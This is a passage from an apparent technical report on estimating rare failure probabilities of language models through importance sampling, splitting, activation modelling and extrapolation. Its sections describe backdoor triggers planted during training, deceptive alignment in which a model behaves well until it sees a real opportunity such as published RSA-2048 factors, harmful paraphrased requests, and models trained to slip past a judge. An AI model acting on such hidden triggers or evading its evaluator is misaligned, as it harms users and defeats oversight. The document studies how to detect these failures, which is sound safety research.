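The formula contains p(x), the unknown quantity. A tester could sample from Q* without knowing p(x) by running the component and discarding every output that isn't a failure, but this is naive sampling again, with about 10,000 runs for each failure in the example. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that generating only failures token by token would require knowing, after each token, the probability that the text will end in failure. Before the first token, that probability is p(x). In practice, testers therefore look for a proposal that is close to the ideal one and easy to sample from.

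### Uneven weights and missed failures

Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. If outputs have limited length and the proposal distribution can produce every failure, the variance is finite, but it can still be too large for the estimate to be useful.

Real weights are never all equal. Let V be the variance of the weights among the proposal's failures, divided by the square of their mean. A formula that Yang and colleagues give for the variance implies a relative error of

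√((1 − r + V)/(rN))

A good proposal therefore has a high r and a low V. These aims conflict because changing a model enough to make failures common usually makes the weights less even.

The problem gets worse with longer outputs because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences accumulate. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two models then typically differ by about 10% on each token, and V is e^(0.01T) − 1 for an output of T tokens. If the proposal still fails 10% of the time, reaching a relative error of 9.5% takes about 2,900 runs for outputs of 100 tokens. For outputs of 1,000 tokens, it takes about 24 million, more than 20 times as many as naive sampling.

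A proposal can also produce one kind of failure too rarely. Suppose half of the overpayments come from a misplaced decimal point and half from refunding the customer's earlier orders as well, so each kind has a probability of 0.00005. The proposal misplaces the decimal point in 9.9% of runs but refunds earlier orders in only 0.1%. It still fails 10% of the time, but the weights are about 0.0005 for a misplaced decimal point and 0.05 for refunding earlier orders.

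There is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 runs from the proposal refunds earlier orders. The estimate would then be about 0.00005, half the true probability. The tester would see about 99 failures with equal weights and calculate a relative error of about 10%. Nothing in the results would suggest a problem. If the proposal could never produce runs that refund earlier orders, more runs would reduce the calculated error without correcting the estimate.

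A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, doesn't detect this. It is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each failure, and estimates how many equally weighted failures would be as informative. In the example it would be 99, the highest possible value for 99 failures. Yang and colleagues use the measure to tune their proposals but caution that it can't show whether a proposal covers failures that nobody has observed.

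### Harmful outputs from an altered model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the 313 harmful requests and five open models from their repeated-sampling test. For each original model, which they call the target, the proposal is an altered variant that produces harmful outputs much more often. The researchers can strengthen the alteration to produce more failures, but the proposal's outputs then resemble the target's less closely. Two techniques keep the proposal close to the target.

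One is mixing. The decoder draws each token from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities:

(1 − α) × variant + α × target

If α is 0.1, a token can be at most ten times as likely under the target as under the mixture, so each factor in the weight is at most ten. Mixing also ensures that the proposal can produce every output the target can.

The other technique is switching, in which the proposal generates the first few tokens and the target generates the rest. Each token after the switch has a probability ratio of 1, so the weight depends only on the tokens before the switch. In the earlier calculation, switching after 20 tokens would reduce the required number of runs to about 1,250 for outputs of any length, if the proposal still failed 10% of the time.

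This works well when the opening largely determines whether the model refuses. It works less well for outputs that begin with a refusal and then provide the harmful information anyway, because the altered variant begins with a refusal less often than the target does and so makes these failures rarer.

The researchers chose the strength of the alteration, the value of α and the switching point with the cross-entropy method:

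1. Take 10% of the requests and generate outputs to them, using a random combination of settings for each output.
2. Have the judge identify the failures, and calculate each one's importance weight.
3. For every combination of settings, calculate the weighted average of log Q(y) over these failures.
4. Use the combination with the highest average for all the requests.

The third step needs no new outputs, because a model can calculate the probability of an existing text in one pass. The logarithm heavily penalises any combination that makes one of the observed failures very unlikely. But a kind of failure that never appeared in the first step does not affect the choice.

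Angell and colleagues then drew 1,000 outputs per request from the chosen proposal and compared their estimates with the failure rates in 10,000 ordinary runs. For all five models, most estimates were close to those rates. In their conference abstract, they report that importance sampling matched naive sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and that 500 runs were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

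The method also worked on questions that don't ask for anything harmful. The researchers used 20 questions that invite sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 that invite made-up facts. On the two models they tested, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling for every number of runs. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

These comparisons provide little evidence about probabilities below one in 10,000. If a request produces one failure in 10,000 ordinary runs, the 95% confidence interval for its probability extends from about one in 395,000 to one in 1,800. The researchers excluded requests that produced no failures in those runs, so the comparisons omit many of the rarest failures. They also used the same judge for both estimates, so agreement between them doesn't show that the judge was right.

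### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues used this method to produce the estimates for paraphrased requests described earlier. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful output was five in a trillion for the original wording and 0.15% for the most dangerous paraphrase. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimates were zero and 14%.

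The lowest estimates may be much too low. A proposal that missed most of the failures could also produce an estimate of five in a trillion, and nobody could check a probability that small by naive sampling. An estimate of zero means only that the judge found no failures among the proposal's outputs.

The high estimates are easier to check. The researchers ran each of 100 requests 100 times on the unaltered models, first in its original wording and then in the wording with the highest estimate.

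| Model | Requests with a harmful output, original wording | Requests with a harmful output, most dangerous wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Importance sampling therefore correctly identified wordings that were much more dangerous in ordinary use. The researchers also used their estimates to forecast the highest failure probability among untested requests.

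Drawing outputs from a proposal doesn't help a tester find dangerous inputs. If a set of refund requests contains no forged note, knowing p(x) exactly for every request would not reveal the risk from forged notes. Wu and Hilton instead apply importance sampling to the inputs.

### A rerun by other researchers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reran Angell and colleagues' method as a comparison for one of their own. They used about 1,000 runs per estimate on Llama-3.1-8B and repeated each estimate five times. For three requests, they compared the average with the result of 10,000 ordinary runs:

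| Request category | Ordinary runs | Importance sampling | Failures among the proposal's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.34% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.88% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% |

The estimates were wrong by 31% to 129%. But in two of the three cases, the proposal produced harmful outputs less often than the unaltered model. A working proposal would make them much more common, so the setup probably differed from the original study's. The table is better evidence that the method is hard to set up than that it fails when set up well.

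Another of their experiments shows the effect of uneven weights. They estimated how often a small story-writing model would produce a very toxic continuation of a harmless opening. About a million ordinary runs gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000. The proposal from Angell and colleagues' method produced toxic stories in 45% of its runs. With equal weights, the 14,336 runs in each test would have given a relative error of about 1%. Instead, the estimates averaged 1.67 in 100,000 across 40 tests, with a standard deviation of 3.72 in 100,000. The same number of ordinary runs would have given a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000, so importance sampling did slightly worse despite producing thousands of failures.

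Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the definition of failure changes. For a different story opening, they built a proposal for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused its outputs to estimate the probability of exceeding lower thresholds.

| Minimum score | Ordinary runs, per 100,000 | Importance sampling, per 100,000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | +3% |
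| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.3 | −20% |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.8 | −36% |
| 3 | 28.9 | 12.1 | −58% |

The proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that counted under the wider definitions. A retailer that built a proposal for overpayments above $5,000 could similarly underestimate the probability of overpayments above $500, so it would need a new proposal whenever it widened its definition of failure.

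### Tests on events with known probabilities

For harmful outputs, a tester can rarely check an estimate below about one in 10,000. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate precisely, such as a particular token appearing in a short text. They add up the probabilities the model gives that token at each step until it first appears, then average the totals over many ordinary runs. This gives an accurate probability even if the token never appears in those runs.

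They propose training a copy of the model to make the event common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's token probabilities. During training, they strengthen the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. They tested the method on 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion.

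The table shows the number of runs of GPT-2 Small needed for 95% of repeated estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. The last column also counts the computation used to train the proposal. The first row is an average over ten events, and each of the other rows is for a single event.

| Event | Probability | Naive runs | Importance-sampling runs | Total computing cost compared with naive sampling |
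|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given token within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times lower |
| Three given tokens in a set order within 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times lower |
| Three given tokens in any order within 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times lower |
| Three common tokens in a set order within 10 tokens | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times higher |

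Importance sampling can therefore work for extremely rare events, although training a proposal isn't worthwhile for common ones. The savings were smaller when the event could happen in more ways, as with three tokens in any order, because the proposal had to cover every order. A real failure, such as an improper refund, can happen in far more ways, and the tester has no equivalent of the token calculation to check the estimate against.

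Yang and colleagues also found that mean squared relative error, a common measure of accuracy, can make a method that misses failures look accurate, even if its estimates are almost always far too low. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has one of 81. For one event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, their estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet by this measure the improvement over naive sampling was larger than for any other event in the comparison. They therefore instead report the factor by which estimates differ from the true probability.

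### Tilted distributions and resampled endings

Dorman and colleagues use a different kind of proposal, which doesn't require an altered model. They start with a score, φ(y), that measures some property of an output, and make high-scoring outputs more common by exponential tilting:

P_b(y) = P(y) × exp(b × φ(y))/Z_b

The number b sets the strength of the tilt, and the constant Z_b makes the probabilities add up to 1. If b is 0.5 and one text scores ten points more than another, the tilt multiplies the ratio of the first text's probability to the second's by e⁵, or about 148. A negative b makes low scores more common. Texts with the same score keep their original proportions, which makes the tilted distribution resemble the ideal proposal.

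A decoder can't draw from this distribution directly, because the score depends on the whole text. The researchers use transition path sampling, a method from computational chemistry that repeatedly changes an existing text:

1. Choose a random point in the text and delete everything after it.
2. Have the original model write a new ending.
3. If the new text's score is higher (for a positive b), keep it. If the score is lower by d, keep the new text with probability exp(−b × d), and otherwise restore the old one.

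When b is 0.5, a new text that scores two points lower than the old one has a 37% chance of replacing it. After enough steps, the texts follow the tilted distribution. Successive texts share their openings, so 1,000 of them give less information than 1,000 independent texts.

One tilt covers only part of the range of scores. Dorman and colleagues therefore run chains with a series of increasingly strong tilts and combine all their texts with some ordinary ones. If a share αⱼ of the texts comes from tilt bⱼ, with constant Zⱼ, the weight of a text is

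1/Σⱼ (αⱼ × exp(bⱼφ(y))/Zⱼ)

The constants Zⱼ are unknown, but each is the average of exp(bⱼφ(y)) over the model's ordinary outputs, so the researchers can estimate them from the same weighted texts. They solve for all the constants together using the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio method. Neighbouring tilts must produce overlapping ranges of scores, or the method can't relate their constants.

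### Hard-to-read children's stories

Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. It wrote 100-token continuations of a sentence about a rhinoceros in a forest. The researchers asked how often the result would be very hard to read, according to the automated readability index:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

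A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and a score of 14 to a university student. In a second experiment, the score was the log probability that the model assigned to its own continuation.

For each score, they generated about eight million texts with 20 tilts, ten in each direction, and added 200,000 ordinary texts. Because the method rewrites only about half of a text at each step, this took just over 400 million tokens. They compared the results with about four million ordinary texts, which took a similar number of tokens.

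The ordinary texts included few or no examples in the tails of either distribution. The tilted samples covered the tails and gave estimates for probabilities several orders of magnitude lower. Their readability scores also extended well beyond those in the model's training data. In the tails, the 96% confidence intervals from the tilted samples were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from naive sampling.

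The confidence intervals don't include all of the error. When the researchers compared estimates from the full chains with estimates from their first halves, the difference was often about half the width of the confidence interval, which suggests that the chains had not run long enough. For some estimates in the tails, the difference was almost as large as the estimate itself. The researchers conclude that these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

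The samples also showed what the failures looked like. Many of the hardest texts to read consisted of repeated syllables, such as the name of a character, "Trurururu", which grew longer each time it appeared. The model gave some of these texts a high probability, although nothing like them was in its training data. Dorman and colleagues suggest that a developer could watch for repeated tokens and stop such outputs early, before there is a finished text whose readability can be calculated.

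The researchers say that Google's models process enough text for a similar analysis in about a second, but generating that many tokens takes far more compute with a large model than with TinyStories-8M. The analysis covers only one prompt and one score. When the researchers tried four other prompts, the method reached further into the tails than naive sampling in every case except the lower tail for one prompt.

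A score that is only 0 or 1 is a poor guide because all harmless texts score the same, however close they are to causing a failure. Dorman and colleagues recommend a related score with many possible values. For the refund component, this could be the size of the refund. Using refund size would help if texts that lead to slightly excessive refunds can be changed gradually into texts that lead to very large ones, but not if the model either follows the policy or pays $9,000.

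The chains can also get stuck. Changing an early word means discarding everything after it, and the new ending usually has a less extreme score, so the method rarely accepts the change. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events, giving it 1.38 times as much computing time as their own method. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of those with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

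### Access to the model

The three methods need different kinds of access and different information about the failure:

| Method | Access to the model | Information about the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Weights | Examples of the behaviour, and a judge |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights, with enough computing power to train a copy | A smooth score that rises as the event becomes more likely, and a judge |
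| Dorman and colleagues | Text only, with the ability to continue a partly written output | A score with many possible values |

A retailer that runs an open model on its own hardware could use any of these methods. A customer of a hosted service could use only Dorman and colleagues' method, and only if the service lets users supply the beginning of an answer. With any other proposal, the tester also needs the probability that the hosted model gives to each token of the output. These probabilities must reflect the decoder settings in use. For example, if top-p sampling rules out a token in an output, the component can't produce that output, so the output's weight is zero.

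Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. For a reasoning model, the weight would have to include the reasoning tokens as well as the answer tokens. For an agent or a longer conversation, the weight would be the product of the weights for all the model's turns. The tester would also need a realistic simulation of the user's replies. The researchers give formulas for both cases but have not tested them. A refund agent that reads an order, checks the policy and exchanges several messages with a customer might write thousands of tokens, and small differences between the proposal and the component could make the weights extremely uneven over that many tokens.

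## Estimates from a model's internal activations or from a related model

Importance sampling works only if the proposal produces some failures. The Alignment Research Center argues that any method that must find a failing input will miss failures whose triggers are too hard to find. Its researchers want to estimate failure probabilities from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer between input and output. Another approach measures failures in a related model that fails more often and extrapolates to the component.

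### Failures with triggers that nobody can find

Suppose someone tampered with the refund component's training so that it pays $9,000 whenever a message contains a particular code of 20 letters and digits. There are about 10³¹ possible codes, and if a nearly correct code has no more effect than a random one, failed attempts don't show which codes to try next. A red team would find nothing and importance sampling would give an estimate of zero, even though the person who chose the code could use it at any time.

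The Alignment Research Center is especially concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and tests but causes harm when it detects a real opportunity. Testers may be unable to imitate that opportunity. For example, a model might behave well until someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge. Testers couldn't fake the factors, because the model could check them by multiplying.

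A tester might detect such a model by estimating its failure probability, without finding the trigger. The tester would define an input distribution broad enough to include the trigger with some tiny probability, such as messages that each contain a random code. Even an imprecise estimate would be enough if it were clearly higher than for a harmless model. The failure would therefore have to be one that a harmless model almost never produces by accident. If a harmless model mistakenly issued a $9,000 refund once in a million requests, that failure would be far too common for this test.

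The researchers give the example of a judge that flags an output only when 20 of its features are all extreme at once, where each is extreme in one run out of 100. A tester could measure each feature's frequency in ordinary runs. If the features are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low to measure by sampling.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is computationally infeasible, but the hashes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any particular one is about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

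### Modelling the activations layer by layer

The Alignment Research Center's simplest proposal has four steps:

1. Describe the input distribution with a simple formula, such as a multivariate normal distribution with a known mean and covariance.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance of the activations after the first layer, and assume that these activations are also normally distributed.
3. Do the same for each later layer, including the layers of the judge, which must also be a neural network.
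4. Calculate the probability that the judge's final output is "failure".

The tester never runs the model on an actual input, so nobody has to find one that fails.

The researchers themselves consider this framework fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how each layer computed its activations. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input that gives "yes" half the time, and the second layer computes it again and checks whether the two answers match. The answers always match, but the method treats them as independent and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

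The approximate distribution can also include combinations of activations that no input could produce. If the network checks its own calculations for consistency, these combinations may make the estimate badly wrong. But if the tester allows only combinations that real inputs produce, the estimate can be positive only when those inputs include a failing one, so the tester again has the problem of searching for one. The researchers suggest tracking summary properties, such as means and covariances, without requiring that any real distribution have them.

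In the forum discussion of the Alignment Research Center's proposal, one commenter objected by comparing it to methods for proving that small changes to an image can't alter a classifier's answer. Some of these methods calculate the range of values that each activation could take, and the ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. The post's author replied that the proposal aims for a best guess, not a proven bound, so its uncertainty need not grow in the same way, but acknowledged that it's hard to know whether a best guess is reasonable, especially after someone has trained the model to lower that guess.

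Another problem is that tracking the correlations between every pair of layers could take at least as much computation as training the model. The author hoped to track only the correlations that training had selected and treat the rest as random.

Missing a correlation can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose a model misbehaves only if five separate checks all indicate that someone has factored RSA-2048. If each check has a one-in-1,000 chance of being positive, and a shared cause makes them always agree, the probability that all five are positive is one in 1,000. Treating them as independent gives 10⁻¹⁵, which is far too low. For an estimate that is too high, suppose a model might invent fake weapon instructions for a novel but never provide real ones. A method that couldn't tell fake instructions from real ones would overestimate the risk. The author agreed that the plan was unlikely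 to work entirely as hoped.

If a developer trains the model to lower the estimated risk, the model may learn to produce harmful outputs that the judge misses. The author thought the judge could still be good enough if it had at least a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe.

### A test on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested some of these ideas on three small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. The models used greedy decoding, so only the inputs varied. The researchers counted the choice of a particular target token as a failure and tried to estimate how often it would happen over a stated input distribution.

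The researchers defined eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words. Apart from a few fixed tokens in some distributions, they drew each input token independently at random. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution to measure the true probabilities, and picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The measurements are uncertain at the low end, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times, which gives a relative error of nearly 50%.

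The researchers compared four methods, each with a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs per target token. With that budget, naive sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

**Independent token gradient importance sampling** makes some input tokens more common and reweights the results. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the target token's score. If token v normally appears at position i with probability pᵢ(v), and its average estimated effect is sᵢ(v), its new probability is proportional to

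pᵢ(v) × exp(sᵢ(v)/T)

The constant T controls the strength of the change. This method chooses each input token separately, so it can miss a target that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same.

**Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling** can find such combinations because it tilts the distribution of whole inputs towards those that give the target token a high score, much as Dorman and colleagues did with outputs. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time.

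**Gaussian logit difference** subtracts the highest token score from the target token's score in each run, so the difference is zero when the model chooses the target. The method assumes that these differences follow a normal distribution and calculates the probability of reaching zero. If the average difference were −10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero would be five standard deviations above the average, and the estimate would be about 3 in 10 million. Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula with adjustable constants.

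**Quadratic logit decomposition** uses the activations just before the model converts them into token scores:

1. Run the model on n inputs and record these activations.
2. Rescale them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the smallest change from the average activations that would make the model choose the target token. This change defines a direction.
4. Split each set of activations into a part along that direction, a, and the remainder, b.
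5. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the share of the n² combinations that would produce the target token.

For example, suppose the model outputs the target only when a and b both have unusual values, each of which occurs in one run in 10,000. If a and b are independent, the target's probability is 10⁻⁸. A set of 65,536 runs would contain about seven unusual values of a and seven of b, but probably no run with both. The 4.3 billion combinations would include about 43 that produce the target, which gives the correct estimate of 10⁻⁸. But if the unusual values never occurred together in real runs, the true probability would be zero and the method would still estimate 10⁻⁸.

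The method saves the most runs when a and b contribute equally to the result. In that case it needs roughly 1/√p runs for a target with probability p, or 10,000 when p is 10⁻⁸. If only one of them matters, it needs about 1/p runs, the same as naive sampling.

### Measuring the errors

Squared error would be useless for comparing these methods because the most common target tokens would dominate it. An estimate that is 10% too low for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ has about 100 times the squared error of an estimate that is 100 times too high for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

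Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, so the measure penalises underestimates more heavily.

An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so the researchers converted each estimate x into axᶜ + b, with constants chosen to minimise the loss. They fitted the constants separately for each method and input distribution, and scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row gives the loss for the best single number, which represents naive sampling.

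| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent token gradient importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods did better than the two methods based on activations or scores. Metropolis–Hastings was clearly the best on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But its estimates were still imprecise, with a loss of 1.48, the same as if every estimate were about 11 times too high or nearly four times too low. Losses also varied between input distributions, from 0.55 to 2.30 on the four-layer model.

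Many more runs improved the estimates from quadratic logit decomposition, but their loss levelled off and remained worse than that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton concluded that the assumption of independence was limiting the method's accuracy. The comparison doesn't account for the fact that quadratic logit decomposition can use the same 65,536 runs for all 256 target tokens, while importance sampling needs new runs for each token, or about 17 million in total.

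Adjusting the estimates is a larger concern, because it uses the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models and inputs without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to give estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Rescaling the activations removes correlations but doesn't make a and b independent. Parulekar and Liu also found that whether quadratic logit decomposition ranked above their own splitting method could depend on the choice of loss.

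Importance sampling might have had a larger lead in the original test if Wu and Hilton had used more advanced versions. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, they didn't try these because they were more interested in activation-based methods. One reason is that a developer could train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to adversarial training, while doing it with an activation-based method might reduce failures that nobody has found.

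The test was also much simpler than a real application. A filter could easily block a single unwanted token, but an improper refund may depend on a long series of tokens or actions. Wu and Hilton suggest turning such a failure into a one-token event by having a second model judge the output and answer yes or no. They also suggest using a separate language model to generate realistic inputs, but they did not test either idea.

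### Estimates without running the model

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a shift in 2025 to the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for some multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. MLPs are simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result.

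Their method tracks the cumulants of the activations. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal distribution. The method starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and approximates how each layer changes them. Tracking higher cumulants takes more computation but makes the estimates more accurate if the layers are wide enough.

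In the test on rare events, the researchers took 205 random networks, each with four hidden layers of 256 units, and estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer would exceed a high threshold. The method took about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. For probabilities of around two in a million, its relative error was below 30%. Naive sampling would need about six million runs to match that. The method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

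However, the method did worse than sampling on some networks with eight hidden layers. Its theoretical guarantees also apply only to random weights, but training selects weights that work together. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder, though they have not yet developed this idea.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that matching random sampling on a trained model with only 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, but the contest is again about random networks. A retailer therefore can't yet use this approach on a language model with billions of parameters.

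### Extrapolating from a related model

Angell and colleagues used altered variants of a model, which fail much more often than the original, as proposal distributions for importance sampling. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) instead created a series of intermediate models between such a variant and the original.

At each step, the decoder samples the next token using a weighted average of the two models' scores:

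α × (original model's score) + (1 − α) × (variant's score)

When α is 0, the outputs come from the variant, and when α is 1, they come from the original. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as α increased, once the failure rate was below about 50%. A tester can therefore measure the rate where failures are common and extend the line to the original model:

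1. Start at α = 0.95 and reduce it in steps of 0.05, with ten runs at each value, until at least half of the runs fail.
2. Increase α again in steps of 0.05, this time with between 13 and 100 runs at each value, until none of the runs fail.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measured failure rates and extend it to α = 1.

Suppose the failure rate is 10% when α is 0.6 and 1% when α is 0.7. If the rate continues to fall tenfold with each increase of 0.1, it will be one in 100,000 for the original model. This extrapolation is sensitive to chance. With 100 runs at each value, the tester would expect ten failures at 0.6 and one at 0.7. If two runs failed at 0.7 instead of one, the estimate for the original model would be 16 times as high. Using more values of α makes the estimate less dependent on any one of them.

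Estimates from the line can also be too low if the original model has a second kind of failure. Suppose this failure occurs once in 10,000 runs at every value of α. A few hundred runs would probably not reveal it, because the first kind of failure is so much more common in the intermediate models. The tester would still estimate one in 100,000, but the true rate would be 11 times as high. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold in other settings.

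They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters, using harmful requests from HarmBench. They selected requests that had produced no harmful output in 100 runs and divided them into two groups according to whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 runs. They measured how often each method gave a higher risk estimate to a random request from the group with failures than to a random one from the other group. The new method matched naive sampling on this measure with up to 30 times fewer runs.

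It also did better than importance sampling, but the comparison used the altered variant directly as the proposal. Angell and colleagues had found ways to keep the proposal closer to the original model, and their version of importance sampling might have done better.

The 30-fold saving applies to ranking requests by risk, which is easier than estimating their failure probabilities because the ranking would be the same even if every estimate were 100 times too high. The groups are also imperfect, since a request with a failure probability of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no failure in 100,000 runs. The method could help a tester decide which requests to examine first, but this experiment doesn't show that it can tell whether a failure rate is below a required limit.

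## Splitting a rare failure into a chain of less rare steps

Splitting uses near misses by the original component, whereas Pernice and Aranguri extrapolated from intermediate models that fail more often than the original. A tester estimates how often the component comes fairly close to failing, then what fraction of those cases come closer still, and so on until some of them fail. Each of these probabilities is larger than the failure probability, which is their product.

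### The algorithm

The tester needs a score that rises as the component gets closer to failing. For the retailer, this could be the amount refunded beyond what the policy allows, with failure at $500. The tester also needs a way to make small changes to a request, such as altering the price, the purchase date or one sentence of the message. The search then has five steps:

1. Draw 1,000 requests from the input distribution, run the component on each and record the scores.
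2. Set a threshold that only the worst tenth of the requests reach.
3. Discard the other requests and copy the worst tenth until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly, several times. Undo any change that takes the score below the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until at least a tenth of the requests fail, then record the share that fail.

The Metropolis–Hastings rule keeps the changes from making unusual requests more common than they are in ordinary use. If a change would produce a request a quarter as common as the old one, the tester accepts it with a probability of 25%. This probability assumes that the tester is as likely to try any change as its reverse. After enough changes, the requests follow the input distribution, restricted to requests that reach the threshold.

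If s is the score and L₁ to L₅ are the thresholds, the failure probability is

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(failure | s ≥ L₅)

Suppose the thresholds turn out to be $2, $8, $25, $75 and $200. A tenth of all requests reach the first, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on. If a tenth of the requests that reach $200 also reach $500, the estimated probability of a request reaching $500 is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

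With 1,000 independent requests per step, the estimate of each one-in-ten probability has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Over six steps, the relative variances add up to about 0.054, giving a relative error of √0.054, or about 23%. Naive sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to match that. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a probability of one in a billion, three more steps would raise the relative error only to 28%, while naive sampling would need about 12 billion runs to match it.

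Counting only the six sets of 1,000 requests underestimates the number of runs, because each change in step 4 also requires one. With ten changes per copy, the search would take about 51,000 runs, which is still about 360 times fewer than naive sampling.

The real error is also larger than 23%, because the requests are not independent. After the first step, all 1,000 requests descend from 100 survivors, and copies of the same survivor stay similar after only a few small changes. If the requests in each of the five later steps gave only as much information as 250 independent ones, the relative error would be about 43%. Errors also carry over between steps, because an unrepresentative set of survivors affects all their descendants. Making more changes to each copy reduces the problem but requires more runs. A tester can measure the remaining random error by repeating the whole search several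 times.

### Early uses and a test on neural networks

Kahn and Harris published an early version of splitting in 1951 to study particle transmission. Engineers have used a form of it called subset simulation for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied the method to neural networks. In one test, they checked 500 properties that should hold for the outputs of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network was small enough for formal verification, which had shown that 172 of the properties could fail and 328 could not.

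Splitting classified all 500 properties correctly, while naive sampling with ten billion inputs missed the eight rarest failures. A typical splitting search took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for naive sampling, even with 10,000 cases and 1,000 changes to each copy. Those settings require ten million runs per step, which is practical for a tiny network but not for a language model.

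Where failures were common enough to measure by naive sampling, the two methods gave similar probabilities. The researchers also tested image classifiers, scoring each image by the classifier's highest score for any wrong category minus its score for the correct one. Images with more pixels needed more changes per copy.

If a component can't fail, the basic algorithm never stops. Webb and colleagues therefore chose a minimum probability and reported zero once the running estimate fell below it. The true probability could still be above that minimum, because the search may have missed the failures. The researchers also note that the method may be unsuitable when an attacker chooses the inputs.

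### Failures without near misses

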